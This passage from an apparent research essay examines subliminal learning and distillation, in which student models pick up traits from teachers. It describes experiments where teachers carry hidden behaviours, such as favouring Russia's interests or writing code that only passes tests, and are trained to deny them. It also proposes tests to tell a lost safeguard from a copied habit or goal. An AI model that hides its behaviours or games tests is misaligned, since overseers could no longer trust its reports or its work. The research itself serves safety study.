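One proposed explanation is that a network uses the same weights for many words and numbers, so making certain numbers more likely also makes certain words more likely. Models built from the same base model would share many of these links, which may be why Cloud and colleagues found the effect strongest in such pairs of teacher and student. But a common base isn't always necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of topics.

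In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect was fragile. Each training conversation opened with a line introducing the model as Qwen. When the researchers removed that line for the test, the share of answers mentioning wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. They couldn't check this for OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found strong effects, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

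A preference that depends on the opening line looks more like a response to a cue than a goal, and it may not be a preference at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier experiments don't show whether a student likes the teacher's favourite thing or just thinks of it more often. In tests with 30 favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often became more likely to name related colours as well as the teacher's favourite. This would make sense if the training had strengthened a group of associations.

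### Learning a behavior before learning to hide it

More complicated behaviors can also pass to a student. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used 14 teachers made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one hidden behavior, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had learned to deny it. The students were copies of the original Llama model, trained on the teachers' answers to everyday requests.

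The researchers, from Redwood Research, then asked both groups 50 questions, such as what made them different from other assistants. With the instruction that pressed hardest for an answer, the teachers admitted their hidden behavior 22% of the time on average and the students 65%. The students' figure is the highest rate at any point in training, which the researchers used because a laboratory could question every saved version.

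Distillation itself doesn't seem to produce false confessions. For 12 of the 14 behaviors, the answers of a student trained from a harmless teacher matched the behavior at most 1.5% of the time. The rate was only 16.5% even for the other two, which were easy to guess.

The students didn't learn the teacher's hidden behavior mainly from visible examples. Removing every training answer that showed the behavior made no significant difference. One teacher became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Students admitted to this pattern more than 80% of the time, even though their training data contained only single replies, which couldn't show it.

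Sharing a base model with the teacher mattered here too. A student with the same pretraining as the teacher but different later training confessed 63% of the time, compared with 18% for a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Developers often distil between versions of one model, as in the ORBIT experiments, so the conditions for this kind of transfer aren't unusual.

With some behaviors, the students confessed more often at first and then less often. Prasanna and colleagues think these students quickly learned about the behavior and only later learned to hide it. The later drop largely disappeared when the teachers had never learned to conceal anything, which supports this explanation. If students generally learn a behavior before they learn its limits, a short distillation could also leave out a useful limit, such as the coding agent's check of what the tests cover, but this is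 a guess from experiments on concealment.

The students also rarely confessed when their teachers had learned to conceal a behavior by another method. They did so at most 7% of the time on average, perhaps because those teachers could themselves no longer identify what they were concealing. Confessions measure what a student can report about a behavior, not how often the student behaves that way.

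### Telling a lost safeguard from a habit or a goal

A student may comply with more harmful requests without having a new goal. The cause may be a lost safeguard, meaning that the student no longer applies a check or limit that it used to apply or that its teacher still applies. The student may also have copied a habit from its teacher, or a goal that it would find new ways to reach. Only a habit or a goal could be a cached instrumental value, and only if the thing pursued was originally useful as a means.

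An experiment with the coding agent could separate them. Researchers would start with a model that usually checks what the tests cover and train two teachers from it, one that stops as soon as the tests pass and one that keeps checking. Two copies of the original model would then learn from one teacher each, on the same tasks, and a third copy would train on its own earlier answers. If all three copies stop checking, the extra training is probably the cause. If only the copy trained by the teacher that stops early does, it learned something from that teacher, and the following situations would help show what.

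| Situation | Lost safeguard | Copied habit | Copied goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test covers the changed function | Reports success | Reports success | Reports success |
| The user says that the test program always reports a pass | Checks the code another way | Still offers the pass as evidence | Still tries to get a pass |
| The user no longer needs a pass, and getting one takes an unfamiliar step | Skips the step | Skips the step | Takes the step |

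The second situation gives both a student and its teacher the previous section's experiment, in which the means is useless. The third separates a habit from a goal. An overeager student might take any extra step, so the researchers should also offer it one that is equally pointless but unrelated to tests.

Each student should also do the tasks at both low and high effort, since a student that checks the tests' coverage only at high effort still has the safeguard. If a student never checks, the researchers could ask it which functions the tests call, to see whether it is able to check.

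One of the hidden behaviors in Prasanna and colleagues' experiments would suit such a test. The teacher writes code that returns exactly the answers the tests expect, without solving the problem. Researchers could tell its student that nobody will run the tests, and see whether it still writes code to pass them.
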